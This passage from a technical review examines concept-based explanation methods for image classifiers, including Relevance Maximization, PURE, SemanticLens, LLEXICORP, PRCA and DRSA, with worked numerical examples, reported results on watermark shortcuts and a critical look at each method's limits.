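The context is relevance divided by activation, and measures how strongly the output responds to the unit in that image. In image A, the other unit pushes the sum down to −0.5, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the unit's high activation of 10 has no effect. In image B, the unit contributes 3 to the output. Activation Maximization ranks A first, while RelMax ranks B first.

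Achtibat and colleagues found that activation and relevance were only loosely related in a middle layer of a ResNet, another common type of image classifier. Average activation and average relevance had a correlation of 0.11 across the positions of one channel. At a single, strongly active position, the correlation across images was 0.55.

### What the two kinds of sample show

For one VGG-16 channel, Activation Maximization and Relevance Maximization (RelMax) select quite different images. The most activating images show brightly coloured cars, bananas and artichokes, while the most relevant ones show grey cars and alligator skin. Eight of the ten classes with the highest average activation are vehicles, but the top three classes by average relevance are alligator, limousine and crocodile. In the alligator image that RelMax ranked first, the channel was the second most relevant in its layer,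 with 5.1% of the total absolute relevance. In the ambulance image that activated it most, it ranked 27th by relevance, with 0.8%.

The most activating and most relevant images can differ even for simple colour detectors. In the first layer of a bird classifier, two channels responded most strongly to green, but the network used one of them to recognise yellow feathers. The most activating images would suggest that both channels are green detectors, whereas the most relevant images for this one were yellow. Its weights suppress blue and respond to yellow almost as strongly as to green.

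RelMax also depended less on the choice between sum and maximum. For a channel that mattered mostly for sea creatures and divers, three of the four criteria selected maritime scenes, while maximum activation selected the legs of long-haired dogs. For a channel that mattered for bow ties, summed activation selected round, orange objects. Across the layers of VGG-16, the sum and the maximum generally selected more of the same images under RelMax than under Activation Maximization. This is evidence that RelMax is more stable, but a stable set of images can still misrepresent a channel, and Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to measure which set explains a channel better.

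They recommend looking at both the most activating and the most relevant images. The most activating images show what can excite a channel, including extreme cases that the network never uses, while the most relevant ones show where it contributes to the chosen output. The top of the RelMax ranking leaves out images in which the channel counted against the output, but sorting from the most negative relevance upwards would show them.

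A reference sample can mislead if it contains something more eye-catching than the pattern the unit responds to. Achtibat and colleagues therefore crop each image to the area that can affect the unit, compute a heatmap of the unit's activation, and black out everything below 40% of the heatmap's maximum. In one set of samples, a red dot on a bird's head and a blue spark from a drill stood out, but the heatmaps highlighted stripes on the bird's breast and a spray of fine, hair-like sparks. The researchers admit in a footnote that the uncropped images had misled them.

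Grouping the samples by class can also help. The overall RelMax set for another channel was a mixture of objects. The three classes that relied on it most were strawberry, ambulance and hen, and their samples showed red berries, red stripes and the red skin on a hen's head.

### The watermark on the safe

Achtibat and colleagues used RelMax to investigate a picture of a safe that VGG-16 had classified correctly. The heatmap highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where the picture had a watermark. The researchers ranked the channels in a late layer by their relevance within this band and examined the top six. The images that most strongly activated these channels suggested that they detected white strokes in general, but the images in which they were most relevant showed that the network used them mainly for written characters.

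To find out how much the prediction depended on the watermark, Achtibat and colleagues set the 20 most relevant channels to zero one after another and recorded the network's confidence in its four most likely classes. The channels helped the network recognise the safe but were not decisive, so it must have had other evidence. They take this as confirmation that the network works properly on safes without watermarks. One picture is weak support for this general claim, because another safe might offer less evidence apart from the watermark.

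The researchers then searched in the opposite direction. They took channel 361, one of the six, and looked for the classes in which it had the most relevance, which means reading down a column of the class-by-unit table instead of along a row. They found similar watermarks in classes such as whistles and mops, where the thin, white lettering is easy to overlook. Conditional heatmaps confirmed that the channel's relevance was on this lettering, and on the whiskers and threads in pictures of pumas and spider webs.

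Pruning the channel (setting it to zero permanently) could therefore cause new mistakes. Suppose it adds 3 to the score for "safe" through the watermark and 3 to the score for "puma" through the whiskers. Pruning it takes 3 from both, and if "puma" was only 2 ahead of the next class, the network now misclassifies the puma. Pruning might also fail to remove the artefact, since other channels respond to the watermark too. Achtibat and colleagues suggest correcting only the affected classes instead.

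### Buttons and keys

Achtibat and colleagues used a similarity score to find the group of channels for buttons and keys. For channels $q$ and $p$, let $\mathbf{a}_q(x)$ and $\mathbf{a}_p(x)$ be the lists of their activations at all positions of image $x$, and let $\mathcal{X}_q$ be the $k$ reference samples of channel $q$:

$$s_{qp} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}_q} \frac{\mathbf{a}_q(x) \cdot \mathbf{a}_p(x)}{\lVert \mathbf{a}_q(x) \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{a}_p(x) \rVert} \qquad\qquad \rho_{qp} = \frac{s_{qp} + s_{pq}}{2}$$

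The score is 1 if the two channels are always active in the same places and in the same proportions, and 0 if they are never active together. For example, activations of (4, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 0) have a similarity of 1, although the first are twice as large. The score contains no information about the layers above, so two channels can have a similarity of 1 even if one raises a class score and the other lowers it.

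The button and key channels came close to this case, being active in similar places but differing in relevance:

| Channels | Pattern in the reference samples | Relevance for "remote control" | Relevance for "laptop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 94 | round buttons and dials | positive | negative |
| 357 | keyboard layouts | negative | positive |
| 446 | both round and angular buttons | none or slightly negative | none or slightly negative |

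A label such as "buttons" would hide these differences, just as merging the channels would.

### Units with several meanings

Some units respond to unrelated patterns. Researchers call these units polysemantic, and units with one meaning monosemantic. No single description fits the reference samples of a polysemantic unit, and if one pattern activates the unit more strongly than another, the top images may show only the stronger one.

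Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, propose splitting such a unit into several "virtual" units. They assume that each meaning has its own circuit, a set of lower units that feeds the unit when that pattern is present. To find the circuits, they take the 100 images that excite unit $k$ most and calculate how much each unit $i$ in the layer below contributed to its activation:

$$R_i = a_i \, \frac{\partial a_k}{\partial a_i}$$

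Each contribution is gradient times input, which matches LRP-0 in a ReLU network. The backward pass starts from the unit itself rather than a class score, so the values show why the unit was active, not what the network used it for. K-means then groups the 100 lists of contributions, and the centre of each group represents one virtual unit. For a new image, the method computes a list in the same way and assigns it to the nearest centre.

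Suppose a unit adds up the activations of two lower units, one for fur and one for parallel lines. Four images excite it equally:

| Image | Contribution of fur | Contribution of lines | Unit's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| dog 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| maze 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| maze 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The unit's activation is the same in all four images, but the contributions form two groups with centres at (4.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 4.5). A new image with contributions of 3 and 1 is closer to the dog centre at (4.5, 0.5), so the method assigns it to the virtual unit for fur.

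An older method clusters the activations of the unit's own layer. Those activations reflect everything in the picture, including things that do not influence the unit. If another unit in that layer responded strongly to grass, and the first dog picture and the first maze picture both contained grass, this method might group those two pictures together. Clustering by contributions avoids this because the grass does not affect the unit being studied.

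Dreyer and colleagues tested the method on the last hidden layer of three ResNets trained on ImageNet. They used CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, to measure how alike the reference samples in each group were. CLIP converts each image or text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar embeddings to images and texts with similar content. A good split should produce small distances between embeddings within each group and large distances between groups.

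By this measure, PURE separated the reference samples better than clustering by activation in all three networks, with two to five groups. For ResNet-101 with two groups, it did nearly as well as clustering the cropped samples by their embeddings in DINOv2, a large image model whose clusters served as the ideal visual separation. In ResNet-50, splitting units in two helped a little for most of the 2,048 units and considerably more for a few hundred. One of these few hundred responded to both printed letters and orcas, and another to both badgers and the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs. With more groups, the groups were often closer together, which suggests that most units do not have several clearly different meanings.

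K-means produces as many groups as the analyst asks for, even if the unit has only one meaning. It can also produce too few, as when two groups failed to separate the three meanings that one unit seemed to have. For some units, many of the most activating images came from one class, such as lacewings, and were so similar that they formed their own group. Because the method starts from the most activating images, it misses any meaning that appears in none of them.

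The CLIP measure is also questionable. One unit seemed to respond to triangular shapes, and its reference samples included toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP put the windmills and the dogs in different groups, although the network apparently treated them as the same pattern. Splitting this unit would make its samples look more uniform but misrepresent what it detects. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call for tests with human judges or in controlled settings where the right answer is known.

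### Labelling units with SemanticLens

Looking at reference samples by hand isn't practical for a network with thousands of units. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, automate the step with a model such as CLIP. For each unit $k$, SemanticLens takes the most activating images (30 are enough for ImageNet), uses CRP to crop them to the part that excited the unit, and averages their embeddings:

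$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_k|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{E}_k} F(x)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_k$ is the set of cropped images and $F$ is the embedding model. Since CLIP can also embed text, an analyst can type in a word and compare it with every unit. The score for unit $k$ and text $t$ uses cosine similarity $s$ and subtracts the unit's similarity to an empty text:

$$\mathrm{score}(k, t) = s(\vartheta_t, \vartheta_k) - s(\vartheta_{\mathrm{empty}}, \vartheta_k)$$

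Suppose one unit has a similarity of 0.30 to "dog" and 0.25 to the empty text, and another has similarities of 0.31 and 0.33. Subtracting the second similarity from the first gives scores of 0.05 and −0.02. A search for "dog" returns the first unit, although its raw similarity to "dog" is lower. The second unit gets no "dog" label because it is less similar to "dog" than to the empty text. To label a unit, SemanticLens picks the best-scoring text from a list the analyst supplies. CRP then gives the unit's relevance for each class, which links the labels to the predictions.

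In a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, the method found more than a hundred units related to dogs, but none for Angus or Hereford cattle. Among the units relevant to the class "ox", it found some for curved horns, rough fur and carts. A few relevant units matched no label, which was useful because it showed the researchers which units to inspect by hand. They linked these units to palm trees, Indian people and watermarks, all of which are common in the ox pictures.

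Dreyer and colleagues then checked whether these features affected the network, using artificial images that showed them without an ox. They measured how well the "ox" score separated these images from real ox pictures, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For images showing only a palm tree, only a cart or only an Indian person, the separation was above 0.98. With all three together, it fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five predictions for more than half of the images. The combination misled the network, though real oxen still scored higher in most comparisons. In 26 other classes, at least some relevant units matched background features or other doubtful evidence, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver".

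The same study tested pruning on a network that detects melanoma, a type of skin cancer. SemanticLens identified 40 of the 512 units in the last hidden layer as detectors of artefacts such as rulers, plasters and reddened skin. The researchers tried two corrections. They either removed these units, or took out the training images that contained real artefacts and retrained the network on images with artificial ones. Both corrections slightly improved accuracy on clean images, which rose from 71.4% to 72.8% for melanoma. But the pruned network remained highly sensitive to the artefacts. Adding a red tint lowered its accuracy on the other skin images by over 20%, and only retraining strongly reduced the sensitivity. The pruned network must have been able to use the artefacts through units that were unlabelled or labelled as something else.

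There are several ways for a label to be wrong or incomplete:

- SemanticLens chooses images by activation, so it describes what excites a unit rather than what the network uses it for. The most activating images for the watermark channel in VGG-16 showed spider webs and whiskers, and a label based on them would probably not mention lettering.
- Averaging the embeddings of a polysemantic unit produces a point between its meanings that may match neither. Dreyer and colleagues report that such units tend to match the expected concepts less well.
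- The label can only come from the analyst's list, and the best match on the list may still be a poor description.
- Two units with the same label can have different roles. Stripes on a zebra and on a fish are similar in meaning, but a network may need to tell them apart.

In its account of the ox class, the study describes unit 179 of one layer as a detector of long-furred animals on green grass, and later links a unit with the same number in the same layer to Indian people. This could be a misprint or a unit with two meanings, and the labels alone are not enough to tell which.

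Dreyer and colleagues also used the embeddings to measure how clear a unit's reference samples are, how similar two units are, and how polysemantic a unit is. In studies with over 200 Amazon Mechanical Turk participants, these measures correlated with human judgements at above 0.74. This supports PURE's assumption that CLIP can be used to judge how reference samples look to people, but it does not show that the samples or their labels capture a unit's role in the network.

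### Writing explanations with a language model

SemanticLens gives each unit a short label. Kůr, Bajger and colleagues (2025), in *LLEXICORP*, use a language model to write a full explanation of one prediction. Their system takes the five most relevant channels that CRP finds in a layer of VGG-16 and sends three kinds of prompt to GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI that accepts both text and images:

1. A naming prompt contains a channel's reference samples and their heatmaps, and asks for the visual pattern they share.
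2. A context prompt contains the new image, the predicted class, the channel's heatmap and relevance, and the name from the previous step. It asks how the pattern appears in the image and how it relates to the class.
3. A summary prompt contains only the resulting texts and asks for a short account in plain language.

For a picture of a lizard that the network classified as an American chameleon, the summary lists "lizards" (40.62%), elongated shapes (21.35%), green leaves or stems (21.29%), a scaly texture (8.60%) and circular holes (8.14%), described as the lizard's eye. The percentages add up to exactly 100, so they appear to be shares of the five channels' combined relevance rather than of the relevance for the whole prediction. A reader could easily conclude that these five patterns explain the whole prediction, although the layer's other channels may hold much of the relevance.

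Kůr and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to rate the explanations for eight ImageNet pictures. The table shows the percentage who agreed with each statement:

| Statement | All five channels | Most relevant channel | Other four channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name fits the reference samples | 78 | 94 | 70–77 |
| The description identifies the highlighted area | 61 | 85 | 52–58 |
| The account of the pattern in the image is reasonable | 67 | 92 | 58–63 |
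| The account helps to understand the prediction | 65 | 92 | 56–58 |

The explanations were convincing for the most relevant channel but much less so for the others. Respondents rated the summaries helpful three quarters of the time, but more helpful than the separate descriptions only a third of the time. The survey had no comparison group, and it measured whether the text seemed plausible, not whether it was true. These ratings are weak evidence that people understood the network, because in the earlier test of CRP the most confident participants did no better than chance.

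One channel illustrates the risk. GPT-4o named it "wooden cylindrical objects arranged in parallel or patterns", based on reference samples of sticks and matches. In a picture of a cheeseburger, the channel's heatmap highlighted the French fries next to the burger. The explanation was that fries resemble sticks and support the prediction because they often come with cheeseburgers. This may be right, but the channel could also respond to any set of parallel edges, and nobody tested whether removing the fries would change the score.

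The instructions in the context prompt make mistakes harder to notice. If the named pattern is missing from the highlighted area, the language model has to check whether the pattern and the area's contents often occur together in real life, so it can justify many poor matches. If it finds no connection, it must treat the pattern as irrelevant to the prediction. But CRP has already shown that the channel contributed, so it is more likely that the name is wrong or the network is using an unexpected strategy, and an analyst would want to know about either. The summary prompt can't correct such errors because it includes no images. In 83% of ratings, participants agreed that the summary added nothing to the separate descriptions, which also means that any wrong name in them is likely to reach the reader.

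## Finding the directions that matter most to the output

Describing a channel is useful only if the channel is a sensible unit. In VGG16, several channels respond to buttons, while a single channel responds to both grey cars and alligator skin. Each layer computes weighted sums of the channels below it, so it can detect a pattern in a mixture of channels as easily as in one. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) argues that subspaces describe such distributed patterns better than single neurons do.

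A direction is a list of weights, one per channel, and a subspace contains every combination of one or more directions. Common ways of choosing directions, such as matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders, usually use only activations, so they can pick a direction that varies a lot between images but hardly affects the output. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) choose directions by their relevance instead.

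### The relevance of a subspace

Let $a$ be the list of activations of a layer's $D$ channels at one image position. The context vector $c$ lists each channel's context at that position, $c_j = R_j / a_j$. In practice, a small constant is added to the denominator, as in the epsilon rule. With LRP-0 in a ReLU network, the context of an active channel is its gradient.

Chormai and colleagues assign relevance to directions by adding two steps to the network that cancel each other out. They use an orthogonal matrix $U$, whose columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Multiplying $a$ by $U^\top$ gives its coordinates along these columns, and multiplying the result by $U$ restores $a$. The output stays the same, but LRP now has an extra layer in which each unit corresponds to a direction.

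Let $U_k$ contain the columns that span subspace $k$, let $u_{jk}$ be row $j$ of $U_k$, and let $h_k = U_k^\top a$ be the coordinates of $a$ in that subspace. The subspace contributes $u_{jk} \cdot h_k$ to activation $a_j$, so the basic propagation rule gives it this relevance:

$$R_k = \sum_j \frac{u_{jk} \cdot h_k}{a_j} R_j = h_k^\top \sum_j u_{jk}\, c_j = (U_k^\top a)^\top (U_k^\top c)$$

The formula projects the activations and the context vector onto the subspace and takes the dot product of the results. If the subspaces together cover the whole layer, their relevances add up to $a^\top U U^\top c = a^\top c$, which is the layer's total relevance.

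In the two-input network, the hidden activations for the input (1, 2) are $a = (3, 1)$ and the context vector is $c = (2, -1)$. The units' relevances are 6 and −1. Along the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the projections are $4/\sqrt{2}$ and $1/\sqrt{2}$, and their product is 2. Along $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, they are $2/\sqrt{2}$ and $3/\sqrt{2}$, and their product is 3. The total is still 5, but neither direction has negative relevance. The choice of directions can therefore affect whether a layer appears to contain evidence against a class.

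Continuing the backward pass from one subspace gives a heatmap for that subspace, as CRP does for one channel. The same formula works for gradient times input and Integrated Gradients if the context vectors are changed. Shapley values don't fit the formula exactly, so Chormai and colleagues compute them for whole channels and use LRP for the last step to the subspaces.

### Principal relevant component analysis

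Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) finds the $d$ directions that capture the most relevance on average over a dataset:

$$\max_U \; \mathbb{E}\left[(U^\top a)^\top (U^\top c)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad U^\top U = I_d$$

For a single direction $u$, the relevance is $(u^\top a)(u^\top c)$, which equals $u^\top a c^\top u$ and also $u^\top c a^\top u$. Its mean is therefore half of $u^\top \Sigma u$, with the symmetric matrix

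$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}\left[a c^\top + c a^\top\right]$$

The directions that maximise this quantity are the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ with the largest eigenvalues. Each captures a mean relevance equal to half its eigenvalue. Standard software can compute them without labels or repeated training runs.

Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) without mean subtraction uses $\mathbb{E}[a a^\top]$ instead. It finds the directions with the largest activations, regardless of how they affect the output. The two methods give the same result if the context vector equals the activations.

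For a single sample with $a = (4, 1)$ and $c = (0, 2)$, the total relevance is 2, all of it from the second channel. The PRCA matrix is

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 8 \\ 8 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 10.25 and −6.25, so the two PRCA directions have relevances of 5.12 and −3.12:

| Direction | Projection of a | Projection of c | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| first channel, (1, 0) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
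| second channel, (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PCA, (0.970, 0.243) | 4.12 | 0.49 | 2 |
| complement of PCA, (0.243, −0.970) | 0 | −1.94 | 0 |
| PRCA, (0.615, 0.788) | 3.25 | 1.58 | 5.12 |
| complement of PRCA, (0.788, −0.615) | 2.54 | −1.23 | −3.12 |

PCA captures exactly the total relevance here because its direction is parallel to $a$, so no activation is left in the complement. Over several samples, PCA can miss the relevance entirely. Suppose a second sample has activations (−4, 1) and the same context vector. The first channel now varies most, so PCA picks (1, 0), which has zero relevance in both samples. The entries of 8 and −8 in $\Sigma$ average to zero, so PRCA picks (0, 1) and captures all the relevance.

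Chormai and colleagues mean this when they say that PRCA can ignore variation that the model does not respond to. However, the example needs a negative activation, which cannot occur after a ReLU. With the first sample alone, PRCA gives the first channel a weight of 0.615, although the output does not respond to it.

### Why a part can exceed the total

A subspace can have more relevance than the whole layer because its complement can have negative relevance. In the example, 5.12 and −3.12 add up to 2, so conservation still holds. For one sample, the PRCA direction lies halfway between $a$ and $c$, and its relevance is

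$$\frac{a^\top c + \lVert a \rVert \, \lVert c \rVert}{2}$$

This is larger than the total unless $a$ and $c$ point the same way. It can be large even if the total is zero. With $a = (4, 0)$ and $c = (0, 2)$, PRCA finds a direction with a relevance of 4 and leaves −4 in the complement.

The surplus occurs in real networks too. Chormai and colleagues fitted directions separately for each of 50 ImageNet classes and measured the mean relevance that reached the input through a single direction. In VGG16-TV, the TorchVision version of VGG16, the first PRCA direction had a relevance of 13.63, more than the whole layer's 11.47. The PCA direction had 1.81, the best single channel 0.97 and a random direction 0.02. In NFNet-F0, a more recent image classifier, the PCA direction had a relevance of −2.22, so the direction with the largest activations counted against the class on average.

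Chormai and colleagues suggest that activations contain inhibitory signals that hide weakly relevant features in ordinary heatmaps, and that PRCA removes these signals. They may be right, but a surplus alone is not evidence for this. In the worked example, neither channel opposes the output, and the −3.12 appears only after the change of directions. The safer reading is that the PRCA direction has the most relevance, that the rest of the layer offsets part of it, and that both amounts depend on how PRCA divides the layer. It would be wrong to say that the direction accounts for 256% of the prediction.

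### Disentangled relevant subspace analysis

PRCA divides a layer into one highly relevant subspace and a remainder. Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) divides the layer into $K$ subspaces meant to represent different prediction strategies. For the class "basketball" in VGG16, four subspaces gave heatmaps that separately highlighted features such as the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

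DRSA uses the positive part of each subspace's relevance in each sample, $R^+_{k,n} = \max(0, R_{k,n})$, and maximises:

$$J(U) = \left( \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sqrt{Q_k} \right)^2 \qquad\qquad Q_k = \sqrt{ \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left(R^+_{k,n}\right)^2 }$$

Squaring the relevances in $Q_k$ gives extra weight to the samples in which a subspace is most relevant. This acts as a soft maximum over samples, and favours subspaces that are highly relevant for some images over those that are slightly relevant for all of them. Taking square roots in $J$ acts as a soft minimum over subspaces, and discourages solutions in which any subspace has almost no relevance.

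Suppose two images each have a total relevance of 4, which two subspaces could divide in three ways:

| Division | Subspace 1, images 1 and 2 | Subspace 2, images 1 and 2 | Q1 and Q2 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one strategy per subspace | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 2.83, 2.83 | 2.83 |
| both subspaces in both images | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 |
| one subspace takes everything | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 | 1 |

DRSA prefers the division with one strategy per subspace, although its mean relevances are the same as those in the second row.

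No formula gives the best $U$ directly, so the algorithm starts with a random orthogonal matrix and alternates between two steps. It changes $U$ slightly in the direction that increases $J$, which usually spoils the right angles between the columns, and then restores them:

$$U \leftarrow U (U^\top U)^{-1/2}$$

Chormai and colleagues ran 5,000 iterations from each of three starting points and kept the result with the highest $J$. This took about 10 minutes for a layer with 512 channels and an hour for one with 1,536. The result may still not be the best possible. A subspace can also have strongly negative relevance in some images without this lowering $J$.

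### Patch-flipping tests

For each of the 50 ImageNet classes, Chormai and colleagues took 500 training images and recorded the activations and context vectors at 20 random positions in each, giving 10,000 pairs per class. They fitted the directions to these pairs and tested them on separate validation images. They did the same for seven classes of Places365, a dataset of scene photographs.

The researchers used a deletion test called patch-flipping. They removed 16 × 16 pixel patches in order of relevance, filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels, and measured the area under the curve of the class score. A smaller area means the score fell faster, as it should if the heatmap ranks the right patches first. However, the altered images look unlike anything the network was trained on.

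To test PRCA, they made heatmaps from a single direction. VGG16-ND is another trained version of VGG16, and the results for all four networks use LRP:

| Heatmap from | VGG16-TV | VGG16-ND | NFNet-F0 | ResNet18, Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 5.97 | 4.98 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
| Random direction | 9.28 | 8.22 | 5.46 | 4.81 |
| Most relevant channel | 7.67 | 6.81 | 4.55 | 3.98 |
| First PCA direction | 7.92 | 6.45 | 6.64 | 3.89 |
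| First PRCA direction | 5.36 | 4.91 | 3.84 | 3.80 |

PRCA did better than the other single directions in every network. On ResNet18, its lead over PCA was only 0.09, with error bars of up to 0.42. Its heatmaps were clearly better than those from the whole layer only for VGG16-TV, and slightly worse for NFNet-F0 and ResNet18. More consistently, one direction out of hundreds preserved most of the information about which patches mattered.

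DRSA produces several heatmaps per image, so it needed a different test. The researchers ranked the patches separately for each of four subspaces, then removed the top patches in all four rankings from the image together. If the subspaces represent different evidence, this should quickly destroy all of it, whereas with four identical heatmaps the top patches would be the same in every ranking.

They compared DRSA with DSA, a version that replaces the context vector with the activations, and with two methods that need labelled images. NetDissect matches each channel to a labelled concept, and Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD) uses directions from classifiers trained to detect such concepts.

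| Subspaces from | VGG16-TV | VGG16-ND | NFNet-F0 | ResNet18, Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No division | 5.97 | 4.98 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
| Random directions | 4.07 | 3.47 | 3.39 | 3.23 |
| NetDissect | 3.36 | 3.03 | – | – |
| IBD | – | – | – | 2.57 |
| DSA | 3.20 | 2.80 | 1.96 | 2.40 |
| DRSA | 2.81 | 2.53 | 1.96 | 2.16 |

For VGG16-TV, random subspaces lowered the area from 5.97 to 4.07, so more than half of DRSA's improvement came from splitting the explanation, even into random parts. The comparison with NetDissect is also somewhat uneven, because DRSA fitted its subspaces to each class while NetDissect used general concepts, and the researchers assigned a concept to every channel even when the match was poor.

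DSA is the most informative comparison because it differs from DRSA only in the context vector. DRSA did better on both versions of VGG16, but the two tied on NFNet-F0, so taking the output into account gave no measurable advantage there. On another measure, separability, DRSA was ahead on all the networks, including NFNet-F0 (1.94 against 1.13):

$$\text{separability} = \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_p \max_k R_{pk} - \max_k \sum_p R_{pk} \right]$$

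Here $R_{pk}$ is the relevance of patch $p$ through subspace $k$. If two subspaces have relevances of (3, 0) and (0, 3) on two patches, the separability is 6 − 3 = 3. If both have (3, 0), it is 3 − 3 = 0. But doubling every relevance also doubles the separability, which gives an advantage to a method that looks for large relevances.

### Removing a watermark

Chormai and colleagues applied DRSA to the Chinese watermarks that *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* had found in carton pictures. They used four subspaces, and the heatmaps of one, S4, highlighted the watermark. They then labelled 100 other carton pictures by hand, 42 of which had the watermark, and used the relevance of S4 to detect it. A randomly chosen picture with the watermark ranked above one without it 91% of the time, compared with 84% for the best of four SpRAy clusters. However, this version of SpRAy used k-means instead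 of spectral clustering. Most of the watermarks are in the same place, which favours SpRAy.

To correct the network, the researchers subtracted the excess relevance of S4 from the carton score:

$$f_{\text{refined}}(x) = f(x) - \max\left(0, \; R_{S4}(x) - \mathbb{E}[R_{S4}]\right)$$

The mean is taken over training pictures of cartons. If the score is 12 and S4 has a relevance of 5 against a mean of 3, the corrected score is 12 − (5 − 3) = 10. Subtracting all of S4's relevance would also have removed valid evidence, because the subspace contained more than the watermark. But many carton pictures have the watermark, so the mean includes some of its effect, which the correction doesn't remove.

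The test used cartons and four classes that the network often confused with them: crates, envelopes, packets and safes. Adding watermarks to a quarter of the pictures without cartons lowered accuracy from about 82% to 76%. The correction recovered 3.6 percentage points without reducing accuracy on the original pictures. Retraining the last layer on pictures with artificial watermarks recovered 4.8 points.

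DRSA has the advantage of needing neither retraining nor artificial examples. A person who already knew which artefact to expect had to recognise S4 as the watermark subspace, although Chormai and colleagues call the approach purely unsupervised.

### Comparing butterflies

DRSA can also compare classes if the analyst fits one set of subspaces to all of them. Chormai and colleagues fitted eight subspaces of NFNet-F0 to 125 training images from each of six butterfly classes. They linked a subspace to a class if the 75th percentile of its relevance within that class was higher than the 85th percentile of its relevance over all six classes. Under this rule, a subspace with the same relevance distribution in every class is not linked to any of them.

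The test found ten links. Six subspaces were each linked to a single class, and two were each linked to two classes. Judging by the heatmaps, one of the shared subspaces responded to yellow surfaces on ringlet and sulphur butterflies, and the other to white dots on monarchs and admirals. Monarchs also had their own subspace for the orange and black texture of their wings, and admirals had one for the orange pattern on theirs.

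Separate heatmaps for each class would not have shown that the network used the same subspace for the white dots on both species. The descriptions are still the researchers' interpretation, and they did not check it with a test such as painting over the dots.

### Manipulated heatmaps

Changes too faint for people to notice can make an image's heatmap look like that of an unrelated picture while barely changing the network's output. Chormai and colleagues used PRCA to examine how this happens inside VGG16-TV. They altered 50 pictures of Tibetan terriers so that each heatmap resembled that of a random image from another class.

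They then split each manipulated heatmap into a part from the first PRCA direction, which was fitted to 500 unaltered training pictures, and a remainder. The PRCA part was still closer to the original heatmap than to the false one. In the remainder, the positive relevance mostly resembled the false heatmap, while the negative relevance resembled part of the original with its sign reversed. When they used more PRCA directions, the PRCA part also came to resemble the false heatmap.

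The manipulation therefore seems to have affected the main direction for the class less than the other directions. This result covers one class and one layer, and the researchers did not optimise the altered images to change the PRCA heatmap. An attacker who knew about PRCA might be able to manipulate that heatmap as well.

### What the choice of subspaces leaves out

PRCA and DRSA require subspaces to be orthogonal, but the directions a network has learned may not be. Suppose a network represents fur by the direction (1, 0) and whiskers by (0.8, 0.6). If one subspace is exactly the fur direction, the other has to be (0, 1), and most of the whisker direction falls into the fur subspace. IBD's directions were not orthogonal, so Chormai and colleagues had to use a modified formula that lacks some of the original's guarantees. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) adds a separate step to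 make labelled concept directions orthogonal, which would be unnecessary if networks always learned them that way.

The analyst also chooses the number of subspaces in advance, and in the main tests all four were the same size. If a class has more than four strategies, some must share a subspace. The soft minimum can also cause strategies to be mixed when one is much weaker than another. For example, keeping strategies with $Q$ values of 9 and 1 in separate subspaces gives $J = 4$, while mixing them into two subspaces with values of 5 each gives $J = 5$. DRSA's objective would therefore favour the mixture if the activations allowed it, which could hide a weak shortcut.

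Each analysis covers one layer, and the best layer depends on the problem. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* notes that researchers often use the layer before the output because later layers represent more abstract concepts. Chormai and colleagues mostly used earlier layers and found that DRSA generally did better than DSA at each of three depths of VGG16. But they fitted the subspaces separately at each depth, so their results don't show how a subspace in one layer develops from subspaces in earlier layers. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* proposes connecting subspaces across layers into circuits, but leaves this to future work.

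Neither method guarantees that a subspace has a meaning people would recognise. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) points out that, under common definitions, any subspace can count as a concept subspace. It proposes testing whether a subspace contains the information about a concept, whether little of that information remains outside it, and whether erasing the subspace leaves other concepts intact. These tests require concept labels. Patch-flipping doesn't replace the tests, because two subspaces can highlight different parts of an image without either matching a concept.

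The class "zebra", which benefited most from DRSA in VGG16-TV, illustrates the difficulty. Chormai and colleagues describe its subspaces in one place as the animal's shape, texture and surroundings, and in another as the body, legs, top of the body and other features.

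## Prototypes of how a class is recognised

Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX) use a few typical relevance patterns, called prototypes, to summarise how a network recognises a class. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method because a list of the concepts behind one prediction doesn't show whether that combination is normal for the class. Comparing the prediction with a prototype shows whether the combination is normal and which of the usual concepts are missing.

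### Fitting a mixture to each class

PCX starts with the training images of one class. For each image, it sums the relevance of each channel in a chosen hidden layer over all positions. The result is a concept relevance vector, with one number per channel. PCX then divides the vector by the sum of its absolute values, so each entry is a share of the total. Directions or subspaces could replace channels, but Dreyer and colleagues used single channels for simplicity.

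Like SpRAy, PCX looks for clusters among the explanations of a class, but its vectors don't record where in the picture the relevance was. PCX describes the clusters with a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the vectors of class $k$ as points from several bell-shaped clouds:

$$p^k(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i^k \, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_i^k, \Sigma_i^k)$$

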